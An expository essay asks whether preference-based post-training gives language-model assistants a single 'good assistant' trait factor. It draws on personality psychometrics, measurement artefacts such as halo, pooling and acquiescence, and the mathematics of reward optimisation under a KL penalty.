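# Does Preference-Based Post-Training Create a General "Good Assistant" Factor in Language Models?

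## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

A general "good assistant" factor, if one exists, is a single dimension that underlies how chat assistants behave. These assistants are built on large language models, which are programs that write text by predicting it piece by piece. Assistants higher on this dimension would be more helpful, honest, agreeable and harmless. The idea comes from the observation that when researchers score many finished assistants on many desirable traits, the same assistants tend to rank near the top across traits.

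In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios in which behaving well has some downside, such as having to admit an embarrassing error or disappoint a user. A language model scored 37 behaviours from 1 to 5. Models that did well in one category, such as honesty, tended to do well in the others, which included safety and acceptance of human oversight. The first principal component (the weighted sum of scores that varies most across the models) accounted for 60 per cent of the variance. Petrova and Burden concluded that alignment, the match between a system's conduct and what people want from it, "behaves as a unified construct", and they likened it to *g*, the general factor that psychologists extract from tests of mental ability.

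One explanation for such a pattern is that much of the training developers give assistants uses a single preference score, which does not measure honesty and charm separately. On this argument, pushing a model towards whatever people like overall may merge its separate traits into one. Petrova and Burden did not test this explanation. They compared finished models and left the comparison of training methods to future work.

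### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Given the opening of a letter, it continues the letter. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions, because pages that contain one question often contain several. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn it into an assistant. Lambert's textbook chapter *Crafting Model Character and Products* quotes Anthropic, which describes this stage as taking its Claude models "from a predictive text model into an AI assistant".

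Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People, or another model, write example answers to example requests, and the base model learns to imitate them. SFT involves no comparison between better and worse answers. After SFT, a model already behaves recognisably like an assistant, so some of an assistant's character may form before preference training begins.

Preference optimisation comes next and uses comparisons between responses. Suppose a user asks for a letter to recover a deposit that a landlord has kept, and the SFT model produces two drafts. Draft A is courteous and clear, and it advises the user to look up the local deadline for returning deposits, since the model does not know where the user lives. Draft B is curt, cites a statute that does not exist and threatens to publish the landlord's home address. A rater prefers A. The training data then contain the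 request, both drafts and the label "A over B", but not the reason for the choice, which may have been A's manners, honesty, usefulness or lack of a threat.

A reward model learns from many such pairs to give each answer a single number, higher for the answers that raters prefer. In the usual set-up, developers fit it so that the difference between two numbers predicts the choice:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

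Here r is the reward, and the function σ turns any difference in reward into a probability between 0 and 1. If Draft A has a reward of 2 and Draft B a reward of 0, the formula gives A an 88 per cent chance of being preferred. If the rewards are equal, each draft has a 50 per cent chance.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, normally with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no separate reward model. It trains directly on the pairs, raising the odds of writing Draft A rather than Draft B above their level in a frozen copy of the starting model. An answer's gain in log-probability over that frozen copy serves as its reward, so DPO also places answers on one scale.

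Actual training is messier than this sequence. Lambert describes character training, in which developers train for named traits such as curiosity or open-mindedness. In the version that Anthropic's Amanda Askell has publicly explained, the model writes requests relevant to a chosen trait, answers them, and ranks its answers by how well they fit a description of the trait. An assistant can therefore acquire a set of good traits simply because its developer specified them.

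### Trait scores, correlation and general factors

A trait is a tendency such as honesty or agreeableness, and a trait score is a number a researcher assigns to it. The score may come from the model's answers to a questionnaire, from ratings of its behaviour, or from activity inside the network. These sources can give different scores. Petrova and Burden point out that a model may endorse honesty and still lie to avoid admitting an error.

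Correlation, written r, measures how closely two scores rise and fall together across a set of cases. It ranges from −1 (a perfect inverse linear relation) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect positive linear relation). The cases can be different models or different answers from one model, and a correlation across models may not hold across one model's answers.

When many traits all correlate positively with one another, researchers often suspect a general factor, a single underlying dimension that accounts for much of the correlation. A large first principal component is weaker evidence for such a factor than it looks, because it can also appear when there is none. Revelle and Wilt (2010) show this in *A methodological critique of claims for a general factor of personality*, using sets of six artificial test items. In every set, the average correlation between items is 0.3 and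 the first component has a size of 2.5 out of a possible 6. In one set, each item correlates at 0.3 with each of the others. In another, the items form two clusters of three, with correlations of 0.75 inside each cluster and zero between them, so no factor is common to all six items.

Revelle and Wilt therefore recommend omega hierarchical instead, which estimates how much of the variance in a total score comes from the general factor. It is 0.72 for the evenly correlated items and 0 for the two clusters.

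### The dispute over a general factor in people

Psychologists have had a similar argument about human personality. Most of them describe it with the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. These dimensions are independent in theory, but the questionnaire scales that measure them are correlated. In an online sample that the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack reported on the blog Replication Index in 2019, neuroticism correlated negatively with the other four scales (−0.13 to −0.21), and those four correlated positively with one another (0.11 to 0.27). The correlations are small, but they all follow the same pattern: people who report one desirable trait, including low neuroticism, tend to report the others.

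Some psychologists interpret this as a real general factor of personality. *The General Factor of Personality* (van der Linden, te Nijenhuis and Bakker, 2010) analyzed Big Five correlations from 212 samples totaling 144,117 people, so the correlations themselves are very unlikely to be due to chance. It found support for a general factor at the top of the trait hierarchy, and people's scores on that factor were related to their supervisors' ratings of their job performance.

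It is harder to say what the factor consists of. In *Establishing the Substantive Interpretation of the GFP*, Hengartner, van der Linden and Dunkel (2017) favour social effectiveness, meaning the wish and the ability to behave in ways that other people welcome. They cite a correlation of 0.88 between the general factor and trait emotional intelligence, along with links to peer-rated likeability. But the same research gives a correlation of only 0.28 with emotional intelligence as an ability. Researchers usually measure the trait with self-report questionnaires and the ability with problems to solve, so the lower correlation is also what one would expect if much of the factor lay in how people describe themselves.

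For self-descriptions, the main rival explanation is halo, in which a rater's overall impression leaks into ratings of separate qualities. The idea goes back to the psychologist E. L. Thorndike in 1920. A rater who likes someone marks that person as kind, diligent and calm without weighing each quality, and people rating themselves can do the same. In *The nature and structure of correlations among Big Five ratings*, Anusic, Schimmack and colleagues (2009) built a model with an explicit halo factor and two broader factors from earlier work. Agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism share the first, alpha, while extraversion and openness share the second, beta. They compared ratings of the same people by different raters, because a dimension that belongs to the person should appear whoever does the rating. Alpha and beta did so to a moderate degree, whereas halo was mainly specific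 to each rater.

Further studies by Anusic and colleagues showed that halo in self-ratings was stable over short intervals and correlated highly with an established measure of evaluative bias. It also correlated more strongly with self-esteem than with the Big Five ratings. They interpreted it as an overly positive view of oneself, which is lasting but a poor guide to whether a person is kind or diligent. Schimmack, who co-authored the model and is therefore a party to the dispute, goes further on Replication Index and treats the general factor as a product of rating bias.

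Another objection is that a questionnaire item can reflect more than one trait. Schimmack's example is "adventurous", which may reflect both extraversion and openness. Counting it only towards extraversion creates a correlation between the two scales. Richardson, Bates and colleagues (2025), in *Are Higher-Order Constructs in Evolutionary Psychology Attributable to Omitted Cross-Loading Bias?*, reanalysed answers from 1,791 American adults with a method that lets every item count towards all five traits. The correlation between neuroticism and agreeableness fell almost to zero, and they concluded that the general factor may well be an artefact of ignoring such overlaps. Adding a general factor did improve the model's fit, and omega hierarchical was 0.79, just under the 0.80 that they treat as adequate. But three of the four neuroticism items were barely related to that factor, although it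 is supposed to cover all of personality.

Revelle and Wilt had reached a similar conclusion by comparing personality data with ability tests. The first component explains about as much variance in both, averaging 42 per cent for the personality sets and 44 per cent for the ability sets, but omega hierarchical averages 0.38 for personality and 0.73 for ability. Their answer to whether a general factor of personality exists is "Not one that is worth talking about." Revelle (2024), in *The seductive beauty of latent variable models*, still warns psychologists against treating such factors as real things without checking whether they are useful. However, *The etiological relationship between the general factors of psychopathology and personality*, a twin study from 2025, lists the general factor of personality among the models with empirical support.

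The dispute carries over to assistants, but there the ratings can change what is being rated. In psychology, halo is a measurement error that leaves the person being rated unchanged. In post-training, the ratings are also the training signal. If the rater chose Draft A because of a generally good impression, that impression affects the reward, and a model trained on it may develop traits that really are correlated.

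### Four claims in one

The statement that preference training creates a good-assistant factor combines four claims. The first is that trait levels rise, so assistants are on average more honest or agreeable than their base models. The second is that scatter shrinks, so assistants differ less from one another on each trait. The third is that correlations between traits rise, so an assistant's honesty better predicts its agreeableness. The fourth is that the single preference signal causes the rise in correlations. None of the first three claims implies the next, as invented scores for four models on a ten-point scale show.

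| Situation | Honesty of the four models | Agreeableness of the same models | Average on each trait | Gap between best and worst | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 4, 1, 3 | 2.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Levels rise | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 7, 9, 6, 8 | 7.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Levels rise and scatter shrinks | 6.75, 7.25, 7.75, 8.25 | 7.25, 8.25, 6.75, 7.75 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Levels and correlation rise | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 7.5 | 3 | 1 |

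Adding five points to every score improves all four models and leaves the differences between them unchanged. Halving each model's distance from the average makes the models more alike, but honesty still does not predict agreeableness. The bottom row has the same averages and gaps as the row where only levels rise, and the same four agreeableness scores. Those scores are assigned to the models differently, so the most honest model is now also the most agreeable. A chart of average scores before and after training would look identical for these two rows.

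Even if correlations do rise between the base model and the assistant, preference optimisation may not be the cause. The model also goes through SFT and often character training, and either could have caused the rise. Comparisons among finished assistants are weaker evidence still, because they include no earlier measurement to show that correlations rose.

At least three other explanations would yield correlated traits without any merging by the preference signal:

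- The dimension may come from human writing. *The General Factor of Personality as Ego-Resiliency* traces the human version back to an early remark that words for character overlap along a gradient from negative to positive, and a model that learns from such text may learn good and bad character as bundles.
- Developers may differ in capability and effort, so that a laboratory with stronger models and more safety staff improves every trait at once; across 19 models, Petrova and Burden's general score correlated at 0.72 with an index of capability.
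- The rater or judge may create the pattern by marking up every quality of an answer that makes a good overall impression, which is halo again, and a study that relies on one judge for all its scores is exposed to it.

These explanations are compatible with the preference account. Preference optimisation might strengthen a dimension that the base model already learned from human text. If so, a weaker version of the good-assistant factor should be detectable in base models.

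## Measuring whether traits have merged, and how the measurement misleads

To test whether post-training merges traits, a researcher chooses the cases to compare, scores each case on several traits, correlates the scores, extracts the first principal component, checks it against random data, and repeats the procedure on base and post-trained models. An error at any step can make traits appear to have merged when they have not.

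### Choosing the cases and scoring the traits

The unit of analysis is what each row of the data table represents. In a study of people, each row is a person. In a study of language models, a row can be a whole model, one persona or prompt given to a single model, or a single answer. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) distinguishes tests for people, which assume a population of distinct individuals with fairly stable traits, from tests that treat one language model as a population of responses to different prompts.

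Correlations across models show whether more honest models are also more agreeable. Correlations within one model show whether the prompts that make it more honest also make it more agreeable. Invented scores for three models, each tested under three prompts, illustrate that the two correlations can have opposite signs.

| Model | Honesty under three prompts | Agreeableness under the same prompts | Average on each trait | Correlation within the model |
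|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 3, 4 | 4, 3, 2 | 3 | −1 |
| B | 5, 6, 7 | 7, 6, 5 | 6 | −1 |
| C | 8, 9, 10 | 10, 9, 8 | 9 | −1 |

Within each model, agreeableness falls as honesty rises, as might happen when a user asks for an opinion on a bad poem. But the correlation between the two traits is +1 across the three models' averages and 0.8 across all nine rows pooled. A researcher relying on either figure would mistake a trade-off that holds in every model for a good-assistant factor.

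In real data, the difference between model C and model A is often general capability. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) ran a factor analysis of 156 models on ten standard benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance. Any trait score that partly rewards competence, such as handling a complicated scenario without mistakes, will partly reflect that factor when the rows are models.

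Some researchers check more than one unit of analysis. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a 240-item questionnaire that 25 models answered repeatedly. Factor analysis found five factors, including a broad "good assistant" factor that draws on 11 of the questionnaire's 12 original dimensions. The same five appeared when the analysis used only each model's average answers. This agreement is less of an independent check than it seems, because each model's scores were so stable from run to run (correlations of 0.965 or more) that differences between models must have dominated both analyses. Neither analysis shows how traits vary together within a single model.

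In the same questionnaire, the 25 models' rankings on direct questions about a trait were unrelated to their rankings on short scenarios meant to measure that trait, with an average correlation of −0.067. A general factor in direct self-descriptions may therefore reflect only how models describe themselves.

### The size of the first component

Once each case has a score on each of k traits, the researcher computes the correlation between every pair of traits and puts the results in a k-by-k matrix. Principal component analysis of this matrix gives each component an eigenvalue, and the eigenvalues add up to k. A component with an eigenvalue of 2 accounts for as much variance as two traits.

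If every pair of traits has the same positive correlation r, the first eigenvalue is

λ₁ = 1 + (k − 1)r.

When every pair of the k traits has the same correlation r, the first component weights all traits equally. Its eigenvalue λ₁ is the sum of any row of the correlation matrix, which contains one 1 and k − 1 copies of r, so λ₁ = 1 + (k − 1)r. Each of the other eigenvalues is 1 − r. Dividing λ₁ by k gives the share of variance that the first component accounts for.

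| Correlation between every pair | Share with 4 traits | Share with 20 traits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 24% |
| 0.6 | 70% | 62% |

With four traits, the first component's share of the variance rises from 40 to 70 per cent when the average correlation rises from 0.2 to 0.6. But an average correlation of 0.2 among twenty traits gives a share of only 24 per cent, so shares from studies with different numbers of traits are not comparable. Even when four traits are unrelated, the first component accounts for 25 per cent of the variance.

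The formula also explains why Revelle and Wilt's two artificial item sets had equally large first components. The first eigenvalue is 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 for the six evenly correlated items and 1 + 2 × 0.75 = 2.5 for each three-item cluster in the other set. The second eigenvalue is 0.7 for the evenly correlated items but 2.5 for the two clusters, because each cluster has its own component.

### Testing against random data

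In a finite sample, unrelated traits never correlate at exactly zero. The first component captures these chance correlations, so its eigenvalue exceeds 1 even for pure noise. With 20 unrelated traits measured on 20 models, the eigenvalue would typically be roughly 3.5, as large as if every pair of traits truly correlated at about 0.13.

Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn published in 1965, corrects for this. The researcher generates many random data tables with the same number of rows and columns as the real one, computes their eigenvalues, and keeps a real component only if its eigenvalue exceeds a threshold set by the random eigenvalues at the same rank. Some researchers use the average random eigenvalue as the threshold, and others use the stricter 95th percentile. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), parallel analysis of benchmark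 scores supported five factors. When the scores were adjusted for model size, the largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34 and a sixth factor narrowly passed, so part of the apparent common dimension was due to the number of parameters.

The number of factors that parallel analysis supports depends heavily on the number of rows. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) examines each model separately. The rows are variants of that model that the researchers had pushed towards different traits by prompting or further training, and the columns are 19 traits. With 73 to 89 variants per model, parallel analysis supported three factors for both the assistant Qwen3.5-9B and its base model. With only the 14 to 18 variants per model that supervised fine-tuning had pushed towards the high end of a trait, it supported one or two. If the researchers had used the large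 set for the base model and the small set for the assistant, post-training would have seemed to merge three factors into one.

Very large samples cause the opposite problem. *semanticfa* (2026), a paper on a statistics package, includes a parallel analysis of 874,434 people's answers to a Big Five questionnaire. The analysis suggested ten factors instead of five, probably because with so many rows even a trivial factor is larger than random data would produce. A study that treats thousands of single answers as rows is open to the same problem. Parallel analysis shows that a component is bigger than chance, but not that it is important or that every trait shares in it, which is what omega hierarchical estimates.

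The last step is to repeat these steps for base and post-trained models, with the same traits, questions and number of cases, and to test whether the correlations differ by more than sampling error. With 24 models, the number that Petrova and Burden tested, a measured correlation of 0.5 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.12 to 0.75, so a rise from 0.2 to 0.5 could easily be due to chance. Averaging over many pairs of traits reduces this uncertainty less than one might expect, because every pair is measured on the same 24 models.

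### Pooling base models with assistants

The simplest way to manufacture a general factor is to put base models and assistants into one table. Suppose honesty and agreeableness are unrelated among base models and unrelated among assistants, each with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and the groups are equally large. Post-training raises both traits by d standard deviations. Compared with the average of the pool, the typical base model is then d/2 too low on both traits and the typical assistant d/2 too high on both. This shared offset adds d²/4 to the covariance of the two traits and to the variance of each, which gives

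r in the pool = (d²/4) / (1 + d²/4).

For d = 1.5 the correlation is 0.5625 / 1.5625 = 0.36. If four unrelated traits all rose by d = 1.5, the first component would explain 52 per cent of the variance instead of 25, even though the relation between the traits had not changed. The same artefact appears when a researcher mixes old and new assistants, if developers have improved all the traits over time.

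The solution is to compute correlations separately at each stage of training, as *The Personality Illusion* (2025) does for self-regulation and the Big Five in base and instruction-tuned models.

### Cleaner scores after post-training

Reliability is the share of variance in a set of scores that comes from real differences between the cases rather than from noise. If the noise in two trait scores is independent, it weakens their observed correlation, which equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. A true correlation of 0.5 therefore appears as 0.20 if both scores have a reliability of 0.4, and as 0.45 if both have a reliability of 0.9. Among four such traits, raising the reliability from 0.4 to 0.9 would increase the first principal component's share of the variance from 40 to about 59 per cent, although the true correlations stayed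 the same.

Post-training may well make scores more reliable, since base models have not been trained to answer questions in a requested format. Even small instruction-tuned models have trouble with this. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave personality questionnaires to 13 instruction-tuned models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They assigned each model five personas and varied the form of the prompt without changing its meaning, for example by labelling the answer options A to E instead of 1 to 5. In models below a billion parameters, the persona had almost no influence on the answers. Its influence grew with model size, but even at 14 billion parameters, the form of the prompt explained more of the variation than the persona did on many questions. Base models are probably noisier still, though the study did not test any, and if so, their traits will look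 less correlated than they are.

Post-training can also lower the measured correlation between traits by making models more alike. Suppose the real differences between models on each trait have a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.25, so that reliability is 0.8. If post-training halves every model's distance from the average, the real variance falls to 0.25 while the noise stays the same, and reliability drops to 0.5. A true correlation of 0.5 between two such traits then appears as 0.25 instead of 0.40. Scores that bunch at the top of the scale have a similar effect. For this reason, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) includes checks on how much of the scale the models used, how often scores reached its floor or ceiling, and how consistently the models differed from one another.

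### Yes-saying and reverse-worded items

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of around 10 per cent for this bias in people. Language models have answer biases too, but their direction varies. In the yes/no tests of *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), some models leaned strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no".

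Differences in how readily models agree with items produce correlations between unrelated traits. Suppose every item on four scales describes something good, so agreeing always raises the score. The traits are independent, each with a variance of 1, and differences in readiness to agree add a shared variance of 0.5 to every scale. Any two scales then correlate at 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.33, and the first principal component accounts for half of the total variance. If assistants differed more in readiness to agree than their base models did, that alone would make the traits look merged.

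Questionnaire designers guard against yes-saying with reverse-worded items. Alongside "I treat people with respect" they include "I am rude to people", and on a five-point scale they score the second item as 6 minus the answer. A model that answers 4 to both gets scores of 4 and 2, which average to a neutral 3, so its yes-saying cancels out.

Many questionnaires contain few or no reverse-worded items. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) found that models answered less consistently when a questionnaire had a more even balance of regular and reverse-worded items. Across 29 questionnaires, the correlation between balance and consistency was −0.95, and the pattern held in all ten variations of the prompt and answer method. Much of what looked like a coherent trait in the unbalanced questionnaires was response bias.

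A model that presents itself favorably will agree with flattering statements and reject unflattering ones, so it will score highly on every desirable trait even when some items are reverse-worded. When another model does the scoring, the judge's good impression of one trait can also raise its ratings of the others (a halo effect).

### Thirty-seven models as survey respondents

*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) audits this kind of structure in 37 assistants. It starts from a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees, with 68 questions grouped into 12 subscales about attitudes to change, engagement at work and job performance. The study had each assistant answer the survey as each of 100 of these employees, using profiles that included age, gender, education and managerial role. For each model, the rows of data are therefore personas, and the relationships between subscales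 are compared with those in real people.

The models used less of the answer scale than people did, avoiding the ends and choosing the midpoint more often. The standard deviation of answers within a single questionnaire averaged 0.79 scale points for the models and 1.19 for people.

Their answers were also more internally consistent, as measured by Cronbach's alpha, which compares the variance of a total score with the variances of its items and is higher when the items move together. Alpha exceeded the human value in 79 per cent of the combinations of model and subscale, with a median excess of 0.05. A high alpha alone does not show that there is a general factor, because alpha depends mainly on the average correlation between items. It is 0.72 for both of Revelle and Wilt's artificial sets, one of which has no general factor.

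A more telling test is whether different subscales stayed distinct, which psychologists call discriminant validity. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė measured it with the heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT), which is the average correlation between items from two different subscales divided by the typical correlation between items of the same subscale. If items correlate at 0.50 within each subscale and at 0.45 across the two, the ratio is 0.9, and the subscales are barely distinguishable in the data. By convention, a ratio above 0.85 is a failure. On average, 67 per cent of a model's subscale pairs failed, compared with 33 per cent (4 of 12) in the human data. Only one model, Qwen 3.5 397B, matched the human rate, and the worst two failed on 11 of 12 pairs.

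They also fitted a bifactor model, which splits what the items have in common into one general factor and a separate factor for each subscale. The general factor's share of this common variance was larger in the models than in people on all four questionnaires, by 0.08 to 0.12. For job performance, it was 0.58 in the models and 0.45 in people. Omega hierarchical was clearly higher in the models only for job performance, by 0.09. It was about the same on the other three questionnaires, where it was already close to 1 in people.

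Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė partly blame the narrow range of answers for the excess consistency. Range alone is an unlikely cause, because shrinking all the answers by the same factor leaves every correlation unchanged, and shrinking them while the noise stays constant lowers correlations. They also hypothesize that a model reads a profile as one overall direction, such as "hardworking", and answers everything accordingly, which fits better. One survey item shows how this could happen. The models' answers to "I don't like changes" correlated at −0.72 on average with a single field in the profile, the personal relevance of the changes at work, compared with −0.14 among the real employees. If many answers depend on the same few cues, subscales that are distinct in people's answers will move together. The models' tendency to agree with statements seems to explain less of the consistency, since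 it was only 0.24 human standard deviations stronger than people's.

The audit included no base models, so it cannot show whether post-training created the excess coherence. It also measured how models portray employees, which may differ from how the models' own honesty and agreeableness vary.

The result also depends on how researchers generate the variation between rows. In *AI Psychometrics*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two Llama models a 13-item survey on whether online product recommendations are useful, whether they are easy to use, and whether the respondent will buy again. All four models generally kept these three scales distinct. Each run started with a random answer to a random question, and the model then answered the remaining questions one at a time with its earlier answers in view. The variation therefore came from random starting points, and the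 models had no profile to reduce to a single dimension. The survey was also short, and its three topics are easier to tell apart than vigour and dedication at work.

### Remedies

Researchers can estimate reliability by repeating the same questions, then correct for noise by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. In the earlier example, 0.20 / 0.4 and 0.45 / 0.9 both give the true correlation of 0.5. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave their models the same 30 profiles 20 times, reliability ranged from 0.52 to 0.93, so even among finished assistants a true correlation of 0.5 could appear as 0.26 in one model and 0.47 in another.

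When reliability is low, small errors in estimating it can change the corrected correlation a lot. If both traits have a reliability of 0.4 but it is estimated at 0.3, an observed correlation of 0.20 is corrected to 0.67 instead of 0.50. The correction also assumes that the noise in different trait scores is independent. If a change in the answer labels pushes all of a model's scores in the same direction, the noise creates a correlation, and the correction makes it bigger.

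Same-checkpoint pairs match each assistant with the base model it was made from. The mix of developers, model sizes and pretraining data is therefore the same on both sides and cannot explain a change in the correlations. Researchers still have to compute the correlations separately for base models and assistants, because pooling the pairs brings back the false 0.36. Correlating the gains in each trait doesn't solve the problem either. If some models receive more post-training than others, their honesty and agreeableness will rise by related amounts even if the traits end up no more correlated than they began.

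To counter flattering self-description, a questionnaire can make respondents choose between equally flattering statements. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the social desirability of statements from a Big Five questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 9. To check the two raters, they compared the models' ratings of 100 trait adjectives with human ratings and found correlations of 0.95. An optimisation program then formed 30 pairs of statements about different traits, with ratings that differed by at most 0.18 within each pair. One pair consists of "Respect others", an agreeableness item, and "Remain calm under pressure", a sign of low neuroticism, both rated 9. The respondent indicates on a seven-point scale which statement is more accurate and by how much.

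Okada and colleagues tested nine assistants from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each playing 50 personas with known Big Five profiles. Each persona answered once when told to be honest and once when told to make the best possible impression. With ordinary ratings, the second instruction shifted scores significantly towards the desirable end for every model on every trait, 45 cases in all. With matched pairs, the shift was significant in only 4 of the 45. However, the profiles measured with matched pairs correlated less strongly with the assigned ones, although most correlations stayed at 0.5 or above. Some of that loss may be because the matched-pair format collected 30 answers, compared with 60 for the ordinary ratings.

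Counting how often a model chooses each trait in forced-choice questions distorts the correlations between traits. Each point for one trait is a point lost for another, so the scores add up to a constant. With five traits of equal variance, the average correlation between them is then −0.25, whatever the model is like. Okada and colleagues avoid this with a statistical model in which a statement's underlying appeal depends on the respondent's trait levels, and each answer reflects the difference in appeal between the two statements.

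Matching statements by desirability can still hide a good-assistant factor. Such a factor would raise the appeal of "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure" by about the same amount, so the difference between them would hardly change. Forced choice can show whether a model has a distinct profile of traits once desirability is equal, but it can barely detect a dimension that consists of being desirable in general. If a general factor disappears under forced choice, it may have been only flattering self-description, or the method may have removed a real factor. Telling these apart requires measuring what models do when nobody asks them to describe themselves.

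## What optimising one reward should do to several traits

Preference training can merge traits only if optimising a single reward links the qualities that go into it. In the standard theory of preference optimisation, a reward that adds up several qualities raises them together but leaves the correlations between them within a model unchanged. The same reward can still make the traits vary along one dimension across models.

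### The optimal policy

A policy is a model's probability of giving each possible answer y to a prompt. Let π₀ be the policy before preference optimisation, normally that of the SFT model, and let r(y) be the reward. RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises

E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

The first term is the average reward of the answers that π generates. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the same answers. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π gives more probability to answers that were unlikely under π₀. The constant β sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from π₀.

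The best policy is the starting policy reweighted by an exponential of the reward, an operation known as exponential tilting:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof, which appears in *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), takes two steps. Solving the equation for r(y) and putting the result into the objective makes the π₀ terms cancel, which leaves β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). Only the second part depends on π, and since a KL divergence is never negative, the objective is highest when π equals π*.

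Suppose the SFT model writes only the two letters to the landlord, equally often, and the rewards are 2 for Draft A and 0 for Draft B. With β = 1, tilting multiplies the odds of Draft A by e² ≈ 7.4, so the model writes it 88 per cent of the time. With β = 2 the share is 73 per cent, and with β = 0.5 it is 98 per cent.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that multiplying every reward by some number has the same effect as dividing β by that number. The ratio of reward to β therefore acts as the dose of preference optimisation. Developers set part of the dose when they choose β, but the dose at a given β is also larger when raters agree more. If 88 per cent of raters prefer Draft A, the fitted difference in reward is 2, but if only 73 per cent do, it is 1.

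The formula covers both main kinds of preference optimisation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the classic reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, as a way to approximate this optimum. It describes DPO as using the formula to remove the explicit reward from the training objective.

### A reward that adds up traits

Now let every answer to a given prompt have a score on each of several traits, collected in a list x. The scores are in standard deviations from the starting model's average. Assume that they follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with covariance matrix Σ, and that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

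r = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

The weights w represent how much raters care about each trait. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses the same form for criteria such as helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness.

Tilting multiplies the normal density by exp(w·x/β), so the new density is proportional to

exp(−½ xᵀΣ⁻¹x + w·x/β).

Completing the square turns this into a constant times exp(−½ (x − m)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − m)), where m = Σw/β. This is a normal distribution whose mean has moved by Σw/β and whose covariance is still Σ. So the spread of each trait and the correlations between traits stay the same, however strongly the reward is optimised.

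For two traits with variance 1 and correlation ρ, the shifts are

trait 1: (w₁ + ρw₂)/β, and trait 2: (w₂ + ρw₁)/β.

Each trait changes partly because it is rewarded directly and partly because it is correlated with the other. Suppose β = 1 and raters care five times as much about helpfulness as about honesty, so that w = (1, 0.2). If the correlation between the two in the starting model is +0.3, helpfulness rises by 1.06 standard deviations and honesty by 0.50. The direct reward for honesty accounts for 0.20 of its rise and the correlation with helpfulness for the other 0.30, so honesty would have risen even if no rater had cared about it.

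If harmlessness replaces honesty in the example and the correlation becomes −0.3, helpfulness rises by 0.94 and harmlessness falls by 0.10, although raters reward both. Harmlessness gains 0.20 from its own reward but loses 0.30 through its negative correlation with helpfulness. It would rise only if raters gave it more than 30% of the weight they give helpfulness. Such a conflict is realistic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) treats the two as partially anti-correlated objectives, and Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, found interference between them inside reward models.

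When breeders select animals for one trait, other traits that vary with it also change, by an amount that depends on the covariance. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) uses the Price equation to derive the biological rule that the change in average traits equals the covariance matrix times the selection pressure on each trait, and shows that many learning algorithms have the same structure. Because the Price equation is an accounting identity, the parallel confirms the algebra but is no evidence about how language models behave.

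The result also applies to the halo effect. If a rater's overall impression is a weighted sum of an answer's qualities, rewarding that impression raises the qualities together but does not change their correlations within the model. Merging the qualities into one factor would require a different kind of reward, or some effect of training that the formula omits.

### Evidence for the covariance rule

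Each entry of Σw is the covariance between one trait and the reward. A researcher can therefore predict which traits will rise by scoring a sample of the starting model's answers, without knowing the weights. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) proves, without assuming a normal distribution, that a small step of optimisation changes any objective in proportion to its covariance with the combined reward.

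They also trained models on weighted sums of two or three objectives. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, helpfulness had the smallest covariance with the combined reward, and the covariance was negative on 42 per cent of the training prompts. With fixed weights, helpfulness ended 0.04 below its starting score on a scale from 0 to 1, while constraint following gained 0.19. The drop in helpfulness had a standard deviation of 0.03 over three runs, so it is better evidence that helpfulness did not rise than that it fell.

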